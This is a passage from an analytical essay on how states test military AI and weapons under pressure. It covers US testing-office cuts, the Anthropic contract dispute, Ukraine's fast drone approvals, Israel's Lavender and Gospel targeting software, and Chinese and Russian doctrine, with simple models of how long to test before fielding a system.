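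His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. That deadline came from the American budget process, so this case shows that a military can cut tests that matter to its own crews even without pressure from a close foreign competitor.

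Slow procurement does not guarantee that testing comes before production either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from concept to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

Scharre nevertheless rejects the phrase "arms race". Scholars usually reserve it for abnormal growth in military spending, often above 10% a year, and he cites an estimate that AI research took about 0.7% of the American defence budget in 2020. That figure is now old, but he also objects to the phrase because it could change how states behave. If officials believe they are in a race, they may cut tests to win it, and if they announce one, their rivals may cut tests too. He prefers "security dilemma", a situation in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. He advised governments to avoid the phrase "arms race", but the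 Department of War used it in its January 2026 AI strategy.

### American testing policy, 2023 to 2026

The department's earlier policy treated assurance as a way to field AI sooner. The policy, called Responsible AI, set out ethical principles in 2020 and a plan with 64 lines of work in 2022, on the theory that troops adopt systems sooner when they trust them. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes that goal. A 2023 data and AI strategy supported the goal, and a memo that year authorised ten posts for the work.

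In the January 2026 strategy, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, put test and evaluation on a list of "blockers" to eliminate, alongside slow contracting, hiring and data sharing. In the same memo, he accepted "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving slowly. He ordered monthly reports on how fast the leading projects deploy, and measures of how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. The public text contains no requirement to measure errors or accidents, so project leaders who follow it may have no data on the failures that speed causes.

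By then the department had cut the office that checks its weapons tests. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to drop functions the law did not require. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He also ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

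The remaining staff told auditors that they had more programmes than before, some in fields they did not know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. It reports that the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, for several reasons, and that its posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026. These figures measure oversight capacity, not how many tests the services skipped or whether any AI system failed as a result.

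The office for Responsible AI was also short of people, with three of its ten authorised posts filled as of February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring, and 29 of the 64 lines of work were incomplete in April, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. The Joint Staff and the Air Force both described problems from that period that the council might have helped with.

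Nine of the ten military organisations that GAO surveyed had still set up oversight bodies for AI or taken steps towards doing so, though a sample of ten organisations, each describing one use of AI, cannot represent the whole department. The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. The president's June memorandum would also add testing capacity if agencies carry it out.

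The Barrier Removal Board cannot set aside the operational test office or the requirement for operational and live-fire testing, because Congress established both by law, but it can set aside the department's own directive on approving autonomous weapons.

The military services may also be able to get around the statutes by using the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps in buying weapons. Military Times reports that in February 2026 the test office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on that route, and that the office's staff feared the services would use such routes to avoid tests required by law. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

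The dispute with Anthropic bears on reliability because it concerns who decides what a model is fit to do. In his memo, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days, which conflicts with the limits Anthropic refused to drop. In October 2026 the company asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the supply-chain designation, according to Bot Mutiny.

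A model can make too many mistakes to be fit for a lawful use. If its maker can rule out that use, the buyer has a second check on whether the model is fit for it, whatever the maker's motives. Once the contract removes that limit, the department has to rely on its own testers. They may not have enough information to judge, since the Air Force told GAO that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms.

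### The department's reasons and its critics

Hegseth argued that the test office's extra functions were redundant and slowed the delivery of good weapons, and estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year. In the AI strategy, he argued that commercial models improve so quickly that troops should not have to work with old ones. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) says it takes "calculated risks" to deliver technology in stages.

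That office used to report to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the department placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering, and some analysts warned that this would reduce its influence. Andrew Mapes, one of its leaders, said the move let it act much faster, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

The case for speed has some merit, because an old model can be less reliable than its replacement and a test office can duplicate work that the services have already done. But states can test faster without testing less. GAO has recommended involving testers when a programme is first planned, testing in repeated short rounds and using digital replicas of weapons. The department fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations in that report, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In the stopping model, changes like those GAO recommended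 raise k, so each month of testing removes more risk, whereas cutting testing staff probably lowers k.

Critics in Congress object to the test office's loss of senior civilians as well as its overall loss of staff. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites GAO's finding that senior civilians had put the test office on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapons programmes. A junior tester who finds a fault may have more trouble than a senior one persuading a general to delay a programme because of it.

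Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used talk of a race with China to set their own, looser risk thresholds (the levels of risk above which someone must act). They argue that elected and regulatory bodies should set these thresholds instead. They add that looser thresholds could weaken the United States, because adversaries can exploit insecure models inside its defences.

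Their best evidence against the race argument is historical. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed early methods of risk analysis for nuclear power during the Cold War. He proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. The United States debated explicit limits on risk even though it faced a dangerous rival. But this example comes from nuclear power, and the same country ran greater risks with its bombs. It shows that rivalry and strict thresholds can coexist, but it is little guide to how often they do in weapons programmes.

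### Rivalry, domestic politics and industry

If rivalry drove the American changes, something about the rivalry should have changed around 2025. The United States was already competing with China when it wrote its Responsible AI plan in 2022. The most obvious change in early 2025 was the new administration. But AI was also improving quickly, and officials may have come to believe a small lead would matter more. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, this would mean a higher m, which can lead to more corner-cutting even when the rival is the same.

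The United States' position in the race fits the rivalry explanation less well. Hegseth wrote that the military already led its adversaries in adopting AI, and that no other military could replicate its combat data. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a state that knows it has a comfortable lead can be careful. Hegseth may have thought the lead was thin. Stafford and colleagues also allow for a leader that hurries to finish before a reckless rival that is behind causes a disaster, but Hegseth did not give that reason.

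The scope of the changes also points towards domestic politics. The 2025 cuts affected testing of every kind of weapon, including weapons with no AI, and Hegseth justified them largely by cost and bureaucracy. The AI strategy applies to drone swarms but also to office software for three million staff, where being a month ahead of China matters far less. A government responding mainly to a rival would have more reason to protect testers in some areas and hurry in others. The Responsible AI council stopped meeting before the new administration took office, which looks more like neglect than a response to either China or Hegseth.

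Industry's role is harder to judge. The 30-day target for fielding new models suits companies that release them often, and several vendors were willing to sell on the department's terms. But Anthropic, one of the leading developers, wanted tighter limits than the department would accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue persuasively that companies have an interest in looser thresholds, but in this dispute it was the department that pushed for looser limits.

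Rivalry may still have made the changes easier to defend. An official who wants to cut a test office for other reasons can say that China is catching up, and opponents will find it hard to prove otherwise. Similarly, fear of a German bomb helped persuade American leaders to accept the risks of the Manhattan Project, but Emery-Xu and colleagues note that unnecessary risk-taking continued after it was clear that Germany would lose. On the American evidence, domestic politics explains the timing and breadth of the cuts better than rivalry does. That explanation will look stronger if a later administration restores the testers' posts while facing the same competition with China. If it keeps the cuts, rivalry will be harder to dismiss as a cause, although governments also leave cuts in place to save money.

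## How war changes the cost of waiting

When a country is under attack, waiting to field a useful system can mean that more of its own people die. If a working jammer would save three soldiers a week, a month of tests means about 13 more deaths, whether or not the tests find a fault. In the earlier model, such a state tests less because its cost of delay has risen, even if it gives harm the same weight as before.

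Another possible explanation is that war makes governments care less about failures, particularly those that kill foreigners. A state that is only in a hurry should loosen its checks most where a failure would do little harm, and restore them when the pressure eases, whereas a state that has stopped caring would have no reason to do either. Ukraine and Israel provide some evidence on both.

### How Ukraine approves a new drone

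Before 2022, Ukraine got most of its weapons from a state-owned conglomerate with Soviet roots. A former adviser to the Ukrainian government wrote *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology* for CSIS, a Washington think tank. The paper compares how long each stage of acquisition took before and after the invasion.

| Stage | Before 2022 | Since the invasion |
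|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | 3–6 months | Weeks to a few months |
| Concept and prototype | 3–20 years | A few weeks to 6 months |
| Testing and approval | 1–2 years | Up to 3 months, often 2 weeks for drones and jammers |
| Contracting | 6–12 months | 1–6 months |
| Manufacture and delivery | 2–5 years | 3–12 months |

The stages of Ukraine's old process add up to between about 7 and 28 years, and testing and approval took only one or two of those years. Much of the remaining time produced no assurance. About a fifth of the research projects under way in 2020 had run for 20 years or more and produced little, and officials told CSIS that many were used for corruption. Most of the time saved is therefore not evidence of how much Ukraine values safety.

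But approval did become less demanding. A new weapon used to go through factory tests, state trials before a military commission, codification (entry in NATO's supply catalogue) and approval for operation. It now needs only approval for operation, which permits limited use in combat. The maker submits five documents, including test results. In *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems (UAS)*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence promises a decision within 10 days if the documents are complete. For drones and jammers, a directorate of the General Staff both runs the tests and issues the approval.

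The government also lets manufacturers test each drone themselves and issue a quality certificate, and the state no longer has to send anyone to inspect the delivery, according to dev.ua's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed the acceptance of drones and electronic warfare*. A further reform followed on 2 March 2026, according to World Law Group's *Ukraine Simplifies the Codification of Military Products* (2026). Manufacturers now approve their own technical specifications, and the state customer has no say in them, as Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*.

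The supplier now writes the specification that testers check its product against, so the state has lost independent assurance. Competition makes up for some of that loss, because Ukraine has more than 500 drone makers and a brigade that dislikes one drone can buy another. But brigades will take much longer to notice that a drone occasionally hits the wrong car than to notice that it misses.

Changes after approval are faster still. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) reports that developers of Delta, the software that gives Ukrainian commanders a shared picture of the battlefield, pushed updates into the live system within days. Unit commanders can also rebuild any drone with whatever parts they think necessary. They used to need permission from the logistics command, but now they only have to sign one document, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Simplified write-offs of equipment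 and streamlined UAV reconfiguration*. A drone may therefore fly with parts that nobody has tested together.

### Trials in combat and on the range

Brave1, a state-led Ukrainian programme founded in April 2023, connects military units with makers and investors and helps makers test their products. Its marketplace lists more than 1,000 products. Products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, though Goussac and Boulanin found few public details of how the review works. Ukraine's digital ministry said in 2024 that it didn't intend to propose rules for defence AI.

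Some tests take place in combat. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian brigade and the firm Tencore tried an AI navigation system for ground robots during a combat mission. Makers also put QR codes on their drones so soldiers can reach a support team when something goes wrong, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point.

Combat produces many trials but poor evidence from each one. A brigade that flies 50 drones a day would need only six days to reach the 299 trials that can rule out a 1% failure rate. But the drone is usually destroyed, jamming may have cut the video, and nobody goes to check what it hit. Ukraine's paperwork doesn't supply the missing evidence, since one write-off document can cover all the drones a unit loses in a day, with photographs or video only if they exist.

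Most public information about AI guidance concerns the last stretch of a drone's flight. The pilot locks onto a target, and the software steers the drone in even if jamming cuts the link. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the success rate at 10–20% without such software and 70–80% with it. It also reports that units need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which fits those rates. One maker told the Kyiv Independent that the rate rose from 20% to 80% in preliminary figures from a single brigade.

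These figures come from makers and interviews, not controlled comparisons. The gain depends heavily on the starting hit rate, which a Ukrainian official in 2024 put at 30–50% for most units and as low as 10% for new pilots, according to the Christian Science Monitor. Success is also loosely defined. Soldiers expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit the tank or trench, but not necessarily the weakest point. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones couldn't reliably hit moving targets.

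In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Teams had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed and were recommended for purchase, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Міноборони та Brave1 провели масштабне випробування БпЛА з АІ-донаведенням*. It was Ukraine's first large test of this technology with a single scenario and clear criteria, although units already used more than 70 AI systems to strike targets. Successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since January, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI*.

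Three attempts give little evidence of one drone's accuracy. If its true hit rate is h, the chance of at least two hits in three independent attempts is 3h² − 2h³. A drone that hits half the time has a 50% chance of passing, and one that hits 30% of the time still has a 22% chance. The combined result is more informative, because if all seven drones hit half the time, six or more would pass in only about 6% of such trials. The group's hit rate is therefore probably above half. The published criteria set no limit on how often a drone may hit the wrong vehicle.

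### When a failure costs only a drone

Military planners call a system "attritable" if it is cheap enough to lose without affecting the battle. Skipping almost all tests of such a system can be rational.

Suppose a brigade flies 100 drones a week and hits 15 targets. A company offers a guidance module that will raise the number of hits to 75 a week if it works and reduce it to zero if it doesn't. If the module works, testing it for two weeks first would forgo 120 hits. If the brigade uses it at once and it fails, the soldiers notice within a day and switch back, and the brigade loses about two hits. Trying the module untested is worthwhile even if the chance that it works is only 2%.

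This depends on a failure causing little loss and being quick to notice and easy to reverse. Ukraine's rules partly follow the same logic. dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense has simplified the rules for using drones* reports that the country's flight rules no longer apply to single-use drones of any size or to reusable ones of up to 15 kg. Ukrinform's *Government simplifies modernization of aviation to combat Shahed-type drones* reports that the government shortened the approval of new weapons and sensors for aircraft and helicopters to one month. Ukraine thus reduced checks most where a failure causes the least loss, as one would expect of a state in a hurry. The evidence is modest, though, because Ukraine loosened both sets of rules.

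Software reliability may matter even in cheap, expendable drones, because drones that run the same software can fail together. If ten drones each hit 75% of the time and fail independently, at least one will almost certainly hit. But if all ten use the same model and the enemy finds a decoy that fools it, all ten can miss. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, and a shared flaw in an order of that size would be expensive even if each drone were cheap.

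In air defence, much more is at stake than the price of the interceptor. A cheap interceptor that misses may let a drone hit a power station or a barracks, and one that picks the wrong target may bring down a friendly aircraft. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians. Investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed and that the crew had misread ambiguous signals under stress. Kreps links the crew's error to insufficient preparation for such conditions. A rushed programme may leave no time to train crews for them, even if the equipment is sound.

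A system can also harm friendly forces while working as intended. The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told CSIS that Ukrainian jamming often interferes with Ukrainian drones. A jammer that causes this problem could still pass a test if it were tested alone.

The presence of civilians changes the calculation most. An error of a few metres that may not matter in an empty field can kill people in a street. Dense buildings also make recognition harder, and CSIS found that the towns of eastern Ukraine often confuse both software and trained operators. The pilot's choice of target is an important safeguard, but once jamming has cut the link, the pilot can't call the drone back if a bus drives into view. A brigade would also be slower to discover this kind of failure than a string of misses, so the argument for trying the module first no longer holds near civilians.

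### Israel's targeting software in Gaza

In Gaza, Israel used software called Gospel to recommend buildings to attack and software called Lavender to mark people as targets. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from anonymous sources. Goussac and Boulanin caution that the lack of precise information makes it hard to judge AI's effect in recent wars.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the AI system Lavender scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to be militants, and at its peak listed about 37,000 people. The army approved wide use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that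 the target was a man. Two of them said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said its rules required analysts to check independently that each target was lawful. Both accounts could be partly true, since the rules could require an independent check and officers could still spend only 20 seconds on it.

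In December 2024 a New York Times investigation supported part of the first account. It found that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The Israeli military acknowledged its rules had changed that day but said its forces had always acted lawfully. This finding is about the rules for strikes and doesn't confirm Lavender's 10% error rate.

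If that rate was right, up to 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were not militants. Yet the accepted error rate reveals less about whose harm counted than the accepted number of bystanders does. Let B be the value a commander places on killing a militant, H the harm assigned to one civilian death, q the chance that the target is not a militant, and b the number of bystanders the strike is expected to kill. The strike seems worthwhile to the commander if:

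(1 − q)·B > (q + b)·H

With q = 0.1 and no bystanders, this holds as long as H is less than nine times B. A commander could count a civilian death as several times worse than a militant's escape and still approve the strike. With 15 bystanders, H must be less than about a seventeenth of B, and even a list with no errors would raise that only to a fifteenth. The figures for 15 bystanders apply to strikes at the reported limit, and many strikes presumably put fewer people at risk. The law doesn't require commanders to use this formula. But a commander who approved a strike at that limit must have given each civilian death very little weight compared with the death of one junior fighter.

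The software's error rate would not include bystander deaths that the commander expected, so an army can improve its targeting software considerably and still kill almost as many civilians as before.

Urgency explains some of this. Israel had just suffered the deadliest attack in its history, and a militant left alive might fire on its soldiers the next day. But urgency is a weaker defence of a 20-second check on someone asleep at home than of a quick decision about an incoming rocket. A hundred analysts working ten hours a day could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names in 37 days, and the campaign lasted much longer. If the officers' accounts are accurate, urgency alone does not explain the practice, and the army also gave little weight to Palestinian civilians. The errors harmed those civilians, while Israeli soldiers stood to benefit from the speed.

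Kreps raises a related problem with Gospel. Public reports don't establish what data it uses, and commanders who can't trace the inputs behind a recommendation can't work out why a strike went wrong. An army that keeps no record of those inputs may not know its own error rate.

### Whether the old standards come back

Several of Ukraine's wartime rules are set to expire. Approval for operation is valid only in wartime, and officials told CSIS that they expect every system to go through the full procedure after the fighting. According to Ukrinform's *Ukraine regulates drone and electronic warfare equipment purchases during martial law*, the simplified purchasing rules for drones apply for as long as martial law does, and the waivers of flight rules last three months longer. This supports the view that Ukraine is in a hurry but still values the old checks, though it is only evidence of intention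 while the war continues.

Restoring the checks will be difficult. dev.ua reports that the ministry codified more than 120 new types of equipment in a single month. If everything approved at that rate over a few years had to go through the pre-war process, which took one or two years per item, the queue would be very long. Hundreds of companies also have an interest in keeping the quick route. Some of the old rules deserve to go, such as one that required operators to put their contact details on their drones. A fair test of success would be whether Ukraine brings back independent trials and inspections, regardless of what happens to the other paperwork.

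Standards can also rise during a war. Besides the September trial, Brave1 and the ministry compared reconnaissance drones from nine makers in November 2026 for resistance to jamming, video quality and flight time. Ukrinform's *Українські дрони на заміну Mavic пройшли тестування* reports that only makers whose drones proved ready for combat moved on to contracts. In September 2024 Ukraine banned the messaging app Telegram on state-issued devices because Russian forces could exploit it. In each case a failure would have hurt Ukraine's own forces, so these examples can't show how strictly Ukraine would act to protect anyone else.

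Israel also tightened some of its rules. The New York Times found that from November 2023 the army halved the number of civilians it would endanger in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no immediate threat, though its limits stayed much looser than before the war. The change came amid international outcry and a need to save ammunition, so it is weak evidence that standards recover once the danger passes.

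### What peacetime states can copy

Many people want other countries to buy weapons the way Ukraine does. Clark and Patt's *Pentagon Should Abandon Soviet-Era Centralized Planning* urges the Pentagon to follow Ukraine's example, and CSIS recommends giving American regional commands more control over what they buy.

The best argument against slow peacetime procedures is that they can provide assurance for a different war from the one a system will face. The American firm Skydio built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when planners had Iraq and Afghanistan in mind. The drone couldn't switch frequencies, and Russian jamming defeated it in Ukraine. Skydio told CSIS that it had warned of this. More tests against the original requirements would not have helped. Skydio's staff then visited Ukraine more than 30 times in two years and used what they learned in the X2's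 successor, which can resist jamming.

But a peacetime army lacks the daily combat use that makes skipping tests tolerable in Ukraine. The brigade with the faulty module found out within a day because it was flying against a real enemy. An army that buys the same module in peacetime and stores it may discover the fault on the first day of a war, in its whole stock at once. A peacetime army also loses less by waiting for tests. Acting as if at war, as the Pentagon has told its staff to do, would bring the risk of untested equipment without the daily evidence that exposes faults.

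Sweden found a better way to field a system quickly. Defense One (2026) describes how its air force, its procurement agency and the manufacturer Saab developed and evaluated Loke, a system for shooting down drones, in 84 days in early 2025. They built it from proven components, so they could draw on existing evidence, and the authorities explicitly approved each departure from the usual process. Loke then protected a NATO air base in Poland from April to September.

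Up to 12 British defence companies will be able to train AI on five million frames of Ukrainian combat footage, which stays inside a protected Ukrainian platform (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). This should make British models better at recognising Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields. Britain would still need its own trials for other places and enemies, and it has time to run them.

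## Do authoritarian states accept less reliable systems?

Ukraine and Israel, both democracies, sharply loosened their checks when they went to war. Yet Western writers on military AI often assume that authoritarian states such as China and Russia have the lowest standards.

The usual argument is that authoritarian leaders are less accountable for accidents. If a weapon kills the wrong people in a democracy, journalists may report it, victims may sue and voters may punish the government. Leaders who expect this have a reason to pay for more tests. Authoritarian leaders can censor the news, control the courts and avoid competitive elections, so the same accident does them less political harm. They can therefore stop testing sooner and field the system first.

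In the earlier stopping model, this lowers L, the loss that decision-makers count when a system fails. Suppose that in a democracy 60 of the 100 units of loss are political (inquiries, lawsuits, lost votes) and 40 are military. Leaders who face only the military loss would test for 2.8 months instead of 4.6 and field the system with a 5% chance of failure instead of 2%.

Unreliable systems weaken a military under any kind of government, so this argument, like the one about rivalry, is stronger for safety than for reliability, and strongest for harm to civilians. Even for civilian harm, it assumes that voters in democracies hear about the deaths and care about them, which is doubtful when the victims are foreign.

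### Whom an autocrat distrusts

Authoritarian leaders also have reasons to be careful. A weapon that acts without orders could start a war they did not choose, and software that officers can direct by themselves could help those officers seize power. If a leader might lose his position because of a failure, L could be larger than in a democracy. At L = 300 the model gives 6.8 months of testing.

Centralised approval can also slow fielding. In *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a RAND Europe study for the British government, Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) question how willing highly centralised governments will be to use AI in their decisions. Dictatorships typically discourage initiative among junior officials, and often set up rival security services so that none becomes too strong. A ruler who won't let officers choose targets may also not want to give them software that recommends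 targets.

A ruler who fears losing control has a strong reason to test whether a drone obeys an order to turn back, but little reason to test whether it can tell an ambulance from a troop carrier. A state led by such a ruler would probably be strict about obedience and might be quite lax about protecting foreign civilians.

Leaders who distrust their soldiers may also prefer automation, as Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, has argued. A drone can't desert, refuse to fire on a crowd or join a coup. Black and colleagues similarly expect autonomous systems to interest authoritarian governments that worry about the quality or loyalty of their troops. Each month without the system leaves these governments relying on people they don't trust, so their cost of delay, d, is higher. Raising d from 1 to 3 in the model cuts testing from 4.6 months to 2.4.

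Distrust can therefore lengthen or shorten testing, depending on whether the ruler is more afraid of the soldiers or of the machines and the officers who run them.

Leaders may also turn to automation because they fear a foreign enemy. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports Horowitz's view that leaders are more likely to automate parts of their nuclear forces if they doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. That doubt depends on a country's arsenal and its enemies, so an elected leader could have it too. But the countries that NTI lists as interested in autonomous weapons, Russia, China and North Korea, are all authoritarian, so it is hard to separate the effect of insecurity from that of the type of government.

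Authoritarian states may also field unreliable systems without meaning to. Black and colleagues note that dictatorships tend to discourage people from stating facts that contradict the official line. A tester who reports that a favoured programme is failing may be taking a personal risk. If testers understate the failure rate, the leader will underestimate the risk, like the optimistic state described earlier, which believed it was accepting a 2% risk when the true figure was 16%.

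Corruption can do the same. In 2024 the Chinese Communist Party expelled Li Shangfu for bribery. He had been defence minister and, before that, head of the armed forces' equipment department. A procurement official who takes bribes may accept faulty equipment however strict the rules are. In both cases the state ends up with worse systems than its leaders think they approved, which is different from giving little weight to harm.

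### What Chinese military writers say about trust and testing

Some of the best public evidence on Chinese attitudes comes from specialists writing for each other. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, concentrating on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or fielding it. Members of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or its academies wrote 20 of these, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. The articles' readers were mostly other Chinese defence experts, so the writers had little reason to try to reassure foreigners.

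The writers generally expected AI to help China catch up with or overtake the United States, but many did not trust the systems available at the time. They complained that nobody could explain a neural network's outputs and that an enemy could fool it with specially designed inputs. Some doubted that AI could tell combatants from non-combatants. They worried that unreliable or uncontrollable weapons could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or hit Chinese forces. They also worried that soldiers who didn't trust a system would use it badly or not at all.

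At least one writer explicitly urged caution in using military AI. But most still seemed to want China to develop AI weapons, which they saw as its best chance of winning a future war.

Data was a particular concern. China has not fought a war for over four decades, so it has little combat data to train models on. Its exercises are smaller and less intense than real fighting, and a model trained on them may behave differently in battle. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the military still keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it. Others pointed out that even real combat data would be hard to label, because battle is confusing and the enemy tries to deceive. Crowded waters also make it hard to tell civilian ships from warships.

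Several writers proposed ways around the shortage, such as simulated data and algorithms that learn from few examples. These might produce a working model, but testers would still need realistic trials to find out how well it works. The testers face the same lack of experience as the people who train it.

The writers agreed that testing was essential, and many thought China's was inadequate. They said the PLA lacked standards for testing intelligent weapons, that trials were expensive and could be dangerous, and that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every possible situation. Some wanted standard datasets for evaluating AI-guided missiles, and dedicated facilities for testing uncrewed equipment. Others wanted everyone from component makers to network suppliers to test their own products before the military combined them. A drone would have to pass tests on its own and then again as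 part of a swarm.

These articles can't show how common such doubts are in China. Bresnick selected the 59 because they discussed obstacles, and his search terms included "strategic stability" and "deterrence", which would tend to find people who worry about escalation. Because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career, he also counted a recommendation to develop some technology as a sign that China lacked it. That is reasonable, but it may count some ordinary research proposals as complaints. Censorship could also make doubts look milder than they are by removing the harshest criticism.

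Many of the writers probably have no access to secret programmes, and Bresnick does not claim that these writers influence decisions. The articles also date from before 2023, so they describe much weaker models than the PLA can use now. They do show that people inside China's defence establishment understood the main technical risks and were free to discuss them in professional journals, so it would be wrong to assume that China fields military AI without knowing about those risks.

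### Chinese testing rules and promises of control

Xi Jinping, who chairs the commission that runs China's armed forces, has signed several sets of rules on buying and testing equipment. The state-run newspaper Global Times presented the 2021 procurement rules as a way to get equipment to troops quickly (*New regulations to provide PLA with rapid, combat-oriented equipment deliveries*, 2021). Regulations on testing and assessment followed in February 2022 (Xinhua, *Xi signs order on military equipment assessment*, 2022). Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a military think tank in Beijing, told Chan of the South China Morning Post that the main purpose of the testing regulations was to give the People's Liberation Army the final decision on weapons, since it is the consumer.

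China's revised rules on military equipment research took effect in March 2025. They cover quality control, acceptance procedures and safety, and aim for high quality, efficiency and low cost (Xinhua, *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research*, 2025).

If the rules work as Zhou describes, they should improve reliability, because an army has a reason to reject unreliable weapons that it would have to fight with. In this respect China moved in the opposite direction from Ukraine, which in 2026 let manufacturers approve their own specifications. But the PLA has no selfish reason to be equally strict about protecting foreign civilians, and no independent parliament or public auditor checks its decisions. The rules are also meant to deliver speed and low cost along with quality. Outsiders know how many articles the rules contain, but not how often a recogniser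 may be wrong and still pass, or what happens when a general wants a weapon that has failed.

China's diplomats put more emphasis on control. Chinese officials often call for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, and in a 2021 paper for a United Nations arms-control conference China urged states to keep weapons under human control. This is a limited commitment for the PLA. In 2018 China had described the autonomous weapons it considered unacceptable as, among other things, impossible to stop once started, so a weapon with an off switch would not fit the description.

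A drone can also be controllable but unreliable. If it always obeys an order to stop but picks the wrong vehicle one time in five, it meets a demand for human control and still kills the wrong people. A state's official position on control is therefore weak evidence of the failure rate it will accept.

### Caution, weakness or show

The PLA wants military AI in large quantities. In tenders from 2023 and 2024, it sought AI for every domain of warfare, according to Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul in *China's Military AI Wish List*. Earlier CSET research found that the PLA was buying AI for intelligence analysis, navigation, target recognition and predicting when equipment would need repair. Chinese state media regularly show new uncrewed vehicles and drone swarms.

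Much less is public about which systems ordinary PLA units operate in 2026, how often those systems fail and what they are allowed to do without a human decision. A tender shows that an office wanted a system, and a vehicle in a parade shows that at least one exists. Neither shows whether the PLA has accepted or rejected an unreliable system.

If the PLA turns out to be fielding AI slowly, the reason could be caution, but it could also be a shortage of chips or skilled people, which would limit even a military willing to take risks. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick writes that China still depended on foreign semiconductors for high-end AI, and that it was unclear whether its military had enough people with the right skills. He adds that centralised decision-making may limit the PLA's use of decision-support systems.

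A better sign of caution would be the PLA waiting for more evidence before fielding a system that works in trials and that China can afford to build in numbers. A state limited mainly by capacity would field the system as soon as it had the chips, data and staff. The published evidence so far does not include a clear case of either.

Chinese concern about control does not seem to be only for show, because specialists writing in Chinese raised the same concern that diplomats expressed abroad. Some of the specialists' reasons were about winning wars, which makes the concern more credible. But the officers who decide which systems to field may not share it. The specialists' articles also express at least as much concern about capacity as about principle. A writer who says that China lacks test standards is describing a weakness that he wants the state to fix, perhaps so that it can field more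 systems.

### Russian practice before and during the war

Russia uses similar language. The national AI strategy that Vladimir Putin revised in February 2024 promotes "trusted" AI technologies, which are supposed to meet security standards and avoid harming people. The strategy is mainly a civilian document, so it can't be read as a standard for weapons.

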